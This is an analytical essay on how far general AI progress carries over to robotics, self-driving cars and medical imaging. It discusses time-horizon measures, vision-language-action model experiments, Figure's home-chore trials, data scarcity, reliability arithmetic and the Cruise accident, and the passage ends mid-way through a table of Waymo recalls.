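METR measured driving by disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the system switches off, because it could not treat driving as a list of tasks to pass or fail. The figures came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two independent phone apps. METR turned miles into minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, gave the two kinds of road equal weight, and left out software versions with few recorded miles.

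If disengagements happen at a constant average rate, once every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to one half when

t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

so a car that needs help once an hour on average has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes. There is no β to estimate, and this part of the method is sounder than the guesswork about mathematics problems.

The data are weaker because owners who report their drives are not a random sample, and METR notes that people may turn the system on only where they know it works well. Drivers also take over for many reasons, some harmless, so a disengagement doesn't always mean a crash was prevented. These biases matter less for the growth rate if they stay constant, but owners who come to trust the system may try it on harder roads, which would make its progress look slower than it was.

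The difference between the rates matters a lot when a system has far to improve. If a car needs help every 20 miles and must go 20,000 miles without it, its reliability has to improve a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

| Rate of progress | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Tesla, 0.6 doublings a year | 16.7 years |
| Software since 2019, one every 196 days | 5.4 years |
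| Software since 2023, one every 131 days | 3.6 years |
| One every four months | 3.3 years |

If the Tesla rate is right, applying the software rate to driving would predict the car more than 13 years too early. The two rates also measure slightly different things. If failures occur at a constant rate, a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousandth as many failures. But in software, a model can handle much longer tasks and still make careless mistakes on short ones. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

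However, the 17-year figure doesn't apply to self-driving cars in general. When METR published its comparison in July 2025, Waymo was already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's system still needed a driver ready to take over. A forecaster who applied Tesla's rate of improvement to the whole field, and thought a thousandfold gain was still needed, would have expected driverless taxis in about 2042.

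Waymo's lead over Tesla doesn't show that its reliability is improving faster, because it may have started much higher. METR wanted to include Waymo but could not get the data it needed. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret that claim. Waymo may also have needed fewer than the ten doublings because it kept to chosen cities. The table therefore applies only to one system on the roads where its owners happened to use it.

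### How a robot controller grows out of a general model

Examining a vision-language-action model can help explain why a field progresses slowly, which growth rates can't show. Such a model is a robot controller that developers make by training a model of images and text to output movements. The work has five stages.

1. Developers start with a general model that can already answer questions about pictures. Its three parts, as *SACQ* (2026) describes them, are a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, a projector, which converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and a language backbone, which processes the picture and the instruction together.
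2. They add an action head, which turns the backbone's output into movements. There are several designs, two of which appear in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026). OpenVLA divides each direction of movement into small steps with a code for each, and predicts the codes one after another, as a language model predicts words. A controller called π0 has a separate "action expert" that outputs continuous movements.
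3. They train the model on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed. *STAR* (2026) credits RT-2 with establishing this approach. RT-2's developers trained it on robot recordings together with ordinary images and text.
4. They usually train it further on the particular robot and chore.
5. In use, the model receives a picture and an instruction and outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, takes a new picture and repeats the cycle.

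General AI progress helps at the first stage, and robotics data are used at the third and fourth. Those datasets can be large by the field's standards. In *GigaBrain-0.7*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 37,000 hours of recorded movement from 16 types of robot body, along with about 270 million examples of images and text.

### Replacing the model underneath

With this design, researchers can change only the general model, which is the cleanest test between the two forecasting methods.

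Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, did this with nine open models of 1.7 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added the same simple action head to each model, increasing its size by less than 1%, then trained all nine on the same robot data and tested them in three simulators. In Calvin, the robot attempts five chores in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours, and its score is the number it finishes. In SimplerEnv, it has to move a carrot, an eggplant and a spoon, and stack cubes. LIBERO's hardest set has ten longer tasks.

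General training made a very large difference. When the researchers gave three of the models only the robot training, starting from random numbers, the average on Calvin fell from between 3.5 and 4.1 chores to between 1.1 and 1.8. On SimplerEnv, success fell from about 50% to about 16%. Scores fell by 56% to 74%, depending on the model and the simulator.

Which general model they used mattered much less predictably.

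| General model | Parameters of the full controller | Calvin, chores out of 5 | SimplerEnv | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, came last on the Calvin simulator but first on SimplerEnv, where the largest model came last. Models that did well on general questions about pictures also did well on Calvin. A forecast based on a general factor requires this relationship to hold in all three simulators, but the researchers found it only in Calvin.

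The problem seems to lie mostly in the vision encoder. Vision encoders learn from web images and their descriptions, which require different details from those needed to guide a gripper. With the encoder frozen and only the rest of the model trained, Qwen2.5VL-7B fell from 4.06 tasks to 2.82 on Calvin, and PaliGemma-1 fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Extra training in pointing at objects, judging distances or planning a robot's actions didn't help. One model became about 20% better at pointing but no better at controlling the robot. Training the encoder on real robot movements raised another model's success rate on SimplerEnv from 28% to 46%, even though the encoder was frozen afterwards.

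These results come from simulations, and SimplerEnv has only 24 trials for each scene, so small differences between models mean little. But the drop without general training is far too large to be chance, and other researchers have also found a drop. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), a controller with a pretrained visual model succeeded in about 97% of tests on LIBERO, while two versions whose visual models started with random weights succeeded in 71% and 84%. Robot data alone was enough for success in most of these tests, so the size of the general model's contribution also depends on the test.

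Evidence from real robots is thinner. Ye and colleagues built robot controllers of the same basic design from three general models. The largest controller, with 8.5 billion parameters in total, succeeded in 92% of fruit-picking trials but never folded a shirt. The smallest, with 3.5 billion, succeeded in 88% and folded the shirt in 30% of trials. A middle-sized one succeeded in only 12% of fruit-picking trials. The researchers caution that they ran the comparison to choose a model, not as a controlled study of size, since image resolution also differed. They then kept the smallest model and added robot data. Fruit handling improved fairly smoothly, while folding clothes depended much more sharply on the amount of data. Adding human demonstrations to 3,000 hours of robot recordings helped further.

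Credit for these controllers' performance can't be divided into shares between general training and robot data, because performance depends on having both. Without general training the controllers lose most of their score, and without robot data their action head is untrained and they can't do anything useful. So far, a good robot seems to require a decent general model, but it is uncertain whether a better general model would improve the robot further.

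### General models with no robot training

Newer experiments, which skip the robot training and let a general model choose each movement, are more favourable to the general factor. In July 2026, though, this approach barely worked. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at controlling robot arms, legged robots and simpler machines. On 40 simulated arm tasks, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts.

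Two months later, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. At every turn, the model received three camera images and the position of the robot's arms, and replied with a position for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometric software calculated the joint movements. Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 trials, while the best of the 40 specialised controllers on the public leaderboard completed 19.3%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.9% with the same controls.

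Almost nothing but the general model changed in this comparison, and the success rate rose from 0.9% to 22.5%. That gain may be too large for the general-factor formula to explain. It raises the log odds of success by about 3.5, which would take 17 to 44 ECI points with the two slopes from Epoch AI's example. At 15 points a year, that is roughly one to three years of progress, but the two models came out less than a year apart. Either RoboDojo scores rise unusually steeply with general capability, or Astra improved in some way that helps with robots in particular. OpenAI may have trained it on material about movement and space, but the researchers could not check this.

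The comparison with specialised controllers also has a flaw, because the language models received written descriptions of each task and its scoring stages, and nobody reran the 40 controllers with the same help. Astra's results are also uneven, which the average doesn't show.

| RoboDojo tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised controller |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 5% |
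| Sort objects according to an instruction | 30% | 1% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59% |

Astra does well when the hard part is understanding what somebody wants. But it succeeded only 4% of the time on the tasks that test precision, compared with 20% for one of the specialised controllers. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. These results suggest that a model gets much of its knowledge of what to do from general training and much of its skill in doing it from robot data. That would also explain part of the disagreement with *VLM4VLA*, whose simulated chores involve such simple instructions that better understanding helps little.

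In tests on real robot arms, general models have improved quickly but still fall well short of full competence. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests after Astra's unsafe movements damaged the equipment. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine general models on six table-top tasks, with 120 trials for each setting and up to 40 actions per trial. Models earned points for partial progress, such as 25% for placing the first of three objects in a safe. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days and reached 48%.

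That doubling time would outpace every other rate in this comparison, but it can't continue for long, because a score of 48% can double only once before reaching the 100% ceiling. The estimate also covers only four months, and an instance of Astra, one of the nine models tested, graded all the trials from video. Most of the 48% came from unfinished tasks. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of their trials, but in 180 attempts to stand two bottles up, the models got one upright six times and never both. The bottles were hard for the arm to reach, so this task partly tested the set-up.

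Weaker models often failed because they didn't grip the object. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts, compared with 32 to 39% for the best models. Stronger models also coped better with sagging arms and misleading camera angles. When unsure of their grip, they tested it by trying to lift the bowl, while weaker models let go and started again. General ability did seem to carry over to a physical skill here, because noticing and correcting one's own errors is also useful in software.

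Speed is another obstacle. The fastest setting took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 for each step of a task. The cheapest model cost $0.38 per step but took more than four minutes. Leet and colleagues also describe a small test by another group in which Astra wrote its own control programs and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups. Each run could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

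Developers can combine the two approaches. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra correct the target and prepare the grip, then hand over to π0.5, a controller trained on robot data. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials on part of RoboDojo and processed about 45% less text and image data than Astra did alone. A better general model now clearly helps robots, most of all in following instructions and recovering from errors, but precise movement still depends heavily on data from robots.

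### Driving and medical images

Developers can build a driving system in much the same way as a robot controller, except that it outputs steering and braking commands instead of gripper positions. A general model might help the system understand roadworks signs or a police officer's gestures, but its contribution is harder to establish than for robots. METR's Tesla figures track successive versions of a whole product, and a new version can bring different training data, a different design and a more powerful computer all at once. The figures therefore don't show how much of the progress came from general AI and how much from driving data.

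The robot results give some reason to expect a general model to help less with driving than with household chores. Astra is good at following open-ended instructions, which a car seldom receives, and weaker with moving targets. In one RoboDojo trial, it missed an object on a conveyor belt. A car also can't wait several seconds, let alone minutes, for a model to choose the next movement. A general model could still help with rare situations if a faster system did the moment-to-moment driving, as in the combination of Astra and π0.5. To measure how much it helped, a company would have to keep its driving data fixed, change the general model and count errors on the same difficult scenes.

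Of the three fields, radiology is the closest to what general models already do. Reading a scan requires no movement, and general models can attempt it without modification because they already take images as input and produce text. The likely weak point is again the vision encoder. Descriptions of web pictures rarely depend on a faint shadow a few millimetres wide, but such a shadow may be the only visible difference between a healthy lung and a diseased one. If medical images resemble robot scenes in this respect, a model could get much better at answering medical questions without getting much better at detecting the shadow, and only training on scans would close the gap.

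A high score on written medical questions doesn't show how far general progress carries over to radiology. A fair test would give general models, specialised programs and radiologists the same unlabelled images, and check both what each finds and what each misses. To separate the effect of general ability from that of training on scans, it would also compare a general model before and after such training, as *VLM4VLA* did with robot data.

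## Household robots: scarce physical data and long chores

Unlike reading scans, housework is almost all movement. Robots still learn to move largely from robot data, so when household robots will arrive depends on where that data will come from. It also depends on reliability, because a chore takes many small actions in a row and a single mistake, such as dropping a glass, can spoil it.

### Moravec's paradox

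Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the basic difficulty in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox, and it surprises people because they find checkers harder than picking up a cup.

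Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to refine the large parts of the brain that do this work, while he thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, picking up a cup feels easy because the brain has so much well-tuned machinery for it, which an engineer has to rebuild from scratch.

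Another explanation is that people can't describe their physical skills. A programmer can write down the rules of checkers but not how hard to squeeze a wet glass. Machine learning gets around this by learning from examples instead of written rules. People have produced centuries of written reasoning for it to learn from, but they have hardly ever recorded the forces their fingers apply.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If physical skill mainly needs a lot of computation, faster computers should help with all physical tasks, and Moravec expected them to close the gap eventually. If the main shortage is recordings of physical tasks, progress has to wait until somebody makes them, however good language models become. Moravec's paradox is also a loose rule. Factory robots were already welding car bodies when he wrote, and people tend to quote the examples that fit.

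### How much data robots have

OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, learned from 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 15 million hours to read that much, assuming three quarters of a word per token. The 37,000 hours of robot recordings used to train GigaBrain-0.7 are about one four-hundredth of that. Newer language models have used far more text than GPT-3.

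Hours are a crude unit because an hour of video contains much more raw information than an hour of reading. However, a robot dataset can include hundreds of repetitions of folding the same towel on the same table.

Developers supplement their scarce data from household robots with data from other sources. When the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its controller π0.5, only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from sources including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and the web. The trained controller could still make beds and hang up towels in homes that were not in its training data.

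To collect more robot data directly, companies use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator usually wears a headset or moves a second copy of the robot, while a computer records the camera footage and joint movements. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Rodney Brooks, describes operators repeating a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times to teach one skill. Each hour of data takes an hour of a person's work and an hour of robot time.

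Teleoperation also fails to capture much of what a hand does. According to Holson, the operator feels no force at the wrists, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, has no sense of touch, and works to a precision of about one to three centimetres. A robot that copies such demonstrations can't learn from them to react to pressure that neither it nor the operator sensed.

Simulation is much cheaper than training on physical robots, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and falls damage no hardware. It works well for balance, because engineers know the weight of each part of the robot and the equations that govern its motion. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a whole-body controller trained in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. Cloth, wet plates and soft packaging are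 much harder to simulate accurately, so a robot trained on simplified versions of them faces a distribution shift, meaning that the data it receives in use differ from its training data.

Companies can also film people, and the amount of data collected this way has started to resemble the amount available for text. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to record themselves doing chores such as cooking and cleaning. In its first four months, the app reached 44,000 weekly users and paid out $15 million. Users were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day, so a single day's uploads exceeded GigaBrain-0.7's entire stock of robot recordings. According to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, the rate was about 35 minutes a second by late September 2026.

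| Collection | Size in hours |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text, at reading speed | about 15 million |
| GigaBrain-0.7's robot recordings | 37,000 |
| Human motion data for Helix 02's whole-body controller | over 1,000 |
| Uploads to Figure's Index | about 43,000 a day |

At that pace, Index would pass 15 million hours in about a year, but not all uploads are usable. Figure screens them for quality and fraud, then discards segments too similar to those it already has. Variety matters at least as much as volume. Figure counts 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours.

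Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. It also contains no motor commands, so the developer has to work out which robot movements would match those of a human body, whose joints and fingers differ from the robot's. Figure's early results with video alone avoided most of this difficulty because they didn't involve handling objects. In *Project Go-Big*, from September 2025, a robot learned to walk to a kitchen table or to the plants when asked, without robot demonstrations.

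Sunday, another home-robot company, is trying a method between video and teleoperation. People in more than 500 households wear its "Skill Capture Gloves" while they work, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies were collecting the wrong data, and that more of it would not give robots skilled hands. Investors value humanoids, he wrote, because a robot shaped like a person could take over manual jobs without anyone rearranging the work. To do that, the robot would need hands about as good as a person's.

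Robot hands have improved slowly. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT by 1961. The usual industrial gripper still has two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for factory work.

Developers hope to get past this with end-to-end learning, in which a system learns to go from input to output without hand-written steps. It has worked for recognising speech, labelling images and generating text. Brooks replies that people had already prepared the input in all three cases. Before a speech system learns anything, for example, engineers cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands. They took these methods from telephone research, which had established what a listener needs to understand a voice. Similarly, image systems use a network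 whose structure was chosen to suit pictures.

Nobody has done the equivalent work for touch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in an article on Brooks's views, reports that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, which are densest near the fingertips. Brooks therefore criticizes the plan of companies such as Figure and Tesla to teach dexterity mostly from video. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up. Brooks considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

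Brooks is convincing about what the recordings lack. His argument from history is weaker, because three successes with carefully prepared input don't prove that a fourth needs the same preparation. He also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots. He complains that investors ask why it bothers making them when humanoids are coming.

Figure answers that generalisation is a data problem, and that its robots will improve with more data, as other learned systems have. But its engineers haven't dismissed touch. Helix 02 takes input from touch sensors and palm cameras, which Figure says let it pick out individual pills. Vargas reports that 1X's NEO also has touch sensing and force control in its hands. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a skill a robot can learn from video without touch. The developers are betting that it can learn most of the skill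 this way and the rest from a much smaller amount of its own experience, while Brooks thinks most of the skill is missing from video.

Folding towels is a poor test of household robots. Holson points out that it needs only pinching, pulling and letting go, that the camera can show whether the grip worked, and that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. He has proposed 15 harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass. In one, the robot must hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

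### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

On 17 September 2026 Figure published the results of its own test of Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure called the test zero-shot because the robots had no training in those homes or on the objects they handled there, although they had trained for the three chores on data Figure collected elsewhere.

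Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules of Figure's test. Figure set aside the test objects beforehand, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores. The robot had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. It got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

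Figure compared two versions of the controller for each chore, both with the same design and chore data. One started from random numbers, while the other had first trained on Index. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) lists the counts from Figure's chart.

| Chore | Needed for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
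| Fold towels | All four folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion. The gain is much too large to be due to chance, even considering that 420 trials in 30 homes provide less evidence about new homes than one trial in each of 420 homes would.

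The source of the gain matters more for forecasting. Helix 02 had started from a general model of images and text, but Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index alone. The robots improved without a pretrained general model, because the company had paid people to film their work. This favours a domain-bottleneck forecast, with data as the bottleneck, but it also shows that spending money can quickly ease the shortage. It doesn't show that general models are useless here, because Figure didn't report a version that started from one and was then trained on Index.

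The strict scoring makes this better evidence than a promotional video. Still, Figure chose the homes, the chores and the time limits, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. Each of the three chores also had its own fine-tuned controller. A fourth chore would need more data, though perhaps not much, since 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore data as Helix 02. In one demonstration, the robot spent more than five minutes on four towels.

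Robots score lower on independent tests that cover a wider range of work. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra and the best specialised controller each completed fewer than a quarter of trials. Helix 2.5 isn't necessarily better than they are, because some RoboDojo tasks require far more precision than putting toys in a basket. But its success rate on three chosen chores is a poor guide to how it would do on other housework.

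Physical Intelligence has focused on handling a wide range of settings, tasks and robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that follows instructions in unfamiliar places, including for multi-stage jobs with kitchen appliances. The controller can also transfer skills from one type of robot to another, which let a robot fold laundry without having seen the task before. If this transfer proves reliable, developers won't need to collect data separately for every robot and chore.

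For now, customers still have to supply their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced in October that developers could upload recordings from their robots, fine-tune the company's latest models on them and run the result over the internet. The company says its models greatly reduce the data and effort a new task requires, a more modest claim than saying a robot can do any chore on arrival.

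### From one step to a whole chore

If a chore has n steps, and the robot completes each with probability p regardless of how the others went, its chance of finishing is

success = pⁿ

A robot with a 98% chance of completing each step of a 20-step chore has a 67% chance of finishing the chore. To finish 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.95% on each step.

Real chores can be long. Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, but The Decoder points out that the company gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

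| Success per step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 36% | 4% |
| 98% | 92% | 67% | 29% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 94% |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 97% |

A robot with 98% success per step would finish the dishwasher only 29% of the time, but in four attempts its makers would have about a three-in-four chance of filming at least one perfect run. A single uncut demonstration is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

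The same formula can be used to estimate the success rate per toy from the share of rooms finished. If the toys in Figure's test were independent of each other, finishing 40% of rooms with about 14 toys means the robot put away each toy with a probability of roughly 94%. Without Index, that probability was about 81%. Figure's eightfold gain in tidy rooms therefore came from cutting failures per toy from 19% to 6%, a threefold improvement. Completion rates for long chores exaggerate progress in this range, but they hide it earlier on, when a robot can get much better at single steps and still finish almost nothing.

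Steps aren't really independent. If failures are concentrated in a few awkward homes, the average success rate across all homes will be higher than the formula predicts, but robots in those homes will rarely finish a chore. Robots can also retry failed steps. Suppose a robot with 98% success per step notices 90% of its failures and retries each of those once, again with a 98% chance of success. Its failure rate per step falls from 2% to about 0.24%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 67% to 95%.

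Stronger general models also did better at noticing and correcting errors when controlling robot arms, so general progress might bring reliable housework sooner even if it never improves the robots' grip. However, trying again doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a glass.

How reliable a household robot must be depends on what happens after a failure. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails at a daily chore three or four times a year, which most owners would probably tolerate. At 56%, it fails about three times a week, and somebody has to check the work every day. That robot may still be worth having for picking up toys, but it isn't good enough for handling anything hot, sharp or fragile.

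### Falls, strength and battery life

A car or a wheeled robot can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall. Edwards (2025) reports in *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots* that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, a distance that few kitchens are large enough to allow.

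A falling robot releases energy equal to its weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops, so a robot twice as heavy releases twice as much energy over the same drop. NEO weighs 30 kilograms and stands 168 centimetres tall. If its centre of mass drops 90 centimetres, the fall releases about 265 joules, as much as a five-kilogram weight dropped from more than five metres. A child standing in the way would absorb only part of that energy, and NEO's soft body would spread the impact.

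Strength has a similar drawback. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) repeats the maker's claims that NEO can lift about 70 kilograms and carry 25, and a machine that strong can injure someone. 1X reduces the danger with padding and restrictions, and SMARTmania reports that the company will block cooking completely at first. Factories can also put barriers around robots, but a family can't do that with a robot that is supposed to make the beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News) reports that BMW added safety barriers and partitions for a ten-month pilot at one of its plants, in which Figure's robots moved more than 90,000 metal parts.

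Battery life seems a smaller obstacle. 1X claims that NEO runs for about four hours, which would be enough for about 120 garments at two minutes each.

### What had reached homes by late 2026

1X's factory in California was producing NEOs by late 2026, but there was no public evidence of widespread use in customers' homes. Market Business News wrote in October that 1X was promising on its order page to make the first American deliveries before the end of the year, at $20,000 for early access, with a $499 monthly subscription to follow. SMARTmania still wrote about the first owners in the future tense and expected no deliveries outside the United States before 2027.

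Its rivals were no further ahead. Figure had no consumer robot on sale, and Gulf News describes the company's Helix 2.5 as a research milestone. Sunday planned a beta test for late 2026. UBTECH had begun shipping its U1, but mainly to businesses.

1X employees help NEO with harder chores by controlling its movements directly, in what the company calls "Expert Mode", whereas robotaxi staff mostly advise a car that drives itself. The owner lets an employee in by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is connected. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras. 1X promises to blur people and to respect rooms the owner has marked as off limits, but the robot can't enter those rooms at all, so it can't clean them.

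Owners can also control the robot themselves with a headset. Tesla was less open about its remote operators. When it showed Optimus robots serving drinks in October 2024, Musk didn't mention on stage that people were controlling some of their actions.

When a robot is teleoperated, a person still does the housework remotely. If an operator cost 1X $20 an hour (an invented figure), a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours, less than an hour a day, with nothing left over for the robot. 1X's plan makes financial sense only if NEO also learns from these sessions to work alone. The company says it does, although owners can refuse to share their data. The hours of remote control per household, and whether they fall over time, will therefore be a better measure of NEO's progress than the number of robots shipped.

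## Self-driving cars: rare events and the miles needed to prove safety

A household robot can pick up a towel it drops, but a self-driving car cannot undo hitting a pedestrian. The car also has to avoid serious mistakes for far longer than any chore lasts. On ordinary streets in four American urban areas, a human driver is in a police-reported crash about once every 250,000 miles, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

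### Why early demonstrations misled

Suppose a self-driving car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. Its chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one is e^(−20/1,000), or 98%. If every mistake caused a crash, the car would crash about 250 times as often as a person, yet a journalist on the demonstration ride would almost certainly not see a crash. The company could improve the odds further by choosing an easy route and good weather.

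When Ford and Lyft made their forecasts in 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Human drivers would have had about five police-reported crashes over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Test cars also usually carried someone who could take over.

The developers' early progress was also misleading. Cars encounter green lights, parked vans and merging traffic on almost every trip, so engineers find and fix mistakes in those situations first, and the number of mistakes falls quickly. The remaining mistakes come from the long tail of rare situations, each of which a test car may not encounter for years.

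### A simple model of the long tail

Number the kinds of driving situation from the most common to the least common, and suppose that the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to i^(−s), where s is greater than 1. Suppose also that a car can handle any kind it has met before. After N miles it has probably met roughly the first N^(1/s) kinds, because the later ones come up less than once in N miles. Adding up the frequencies of all the later kinds gives

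share of driving not yet seen ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/s))

At s = 1.5, the ten most common kinds make up 76% of driving, and the hundred most common make up 92%. Even the 10,000 most common leave out nearly 1%. The exponent is one third, so reducing surprises to a tenth takes a thousand times as many miles.

| s | Miles needed to halve the surprises | Miles needed for ten times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
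| 1.5 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.2 | 64 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |

When s is 1.5, going from a thousand miles to a million makes surprises ten times rarer, and a few test cars can drive that far in a year. The next tenfold improvement takes a billion miles, more than three times what Waymo's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Anyone who watched the first improvement and expected the second to take about as long would have predicted driverless cars far too early.

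This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured s for driving and there is no natural way to count "kinds" of situation. Developers can also reduce surprises faster than the model predicts. They can simulate a rare event thousands of times without waiting for it on the road, and a car that has learned to avoid pedestrians doesn't need to have seen one in a dinosaur costume to avoid that person too. If one skill covers many rare situations, surprises fall much faster than the formula predicts, and developers who put general models into cars hope for this effect. A company can also avoid some rare situations by keeping its cars out of snow, or have a car stop and ask a person for help.

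However, the model is too optimistic in other ways. A car may still handle a situation badly after encountering it before. Stopping or pulling over can also be the wrong response.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, and the car began to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. The woman was still underneath and was dragged about six metres, which Teoh and colleagues say likely injured her further.

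Pulling over is sensible after almost any minor collision, because a car stopped in the road is a hazard to traffic. To do so safely here, the software had to detect that a person was under the car, and it failed to. A developer would need an enormous number of road miles to encounter this sequence by chance, though an engineer might have thought of it and simulated it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety and of initially failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then stopped all driverless operation and recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for submitting incomplete crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

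A single crash is poor evidence of a company's crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found 38 crashes of driverless Cruise cars in 2023 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo, but they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they lacked usable mileage data. Even so, one accident and the way it was handled stopped Cruise's service. Uber's programme had run into similar trouble after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Forecasts for this field therefore have to allow for single accidents that set a company back by years, even if its average safety record is good.

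### Waymo's school-bus violations and other recalls

Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means that it changes their software and reports the defect to NHTSA. Its recalls since 2025 provide an unusually good list of the rare events that self-driving cars encounter.

| Recall filed | Situation | What the car might do | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gate or chain across the way | Hit it | 1,212 |
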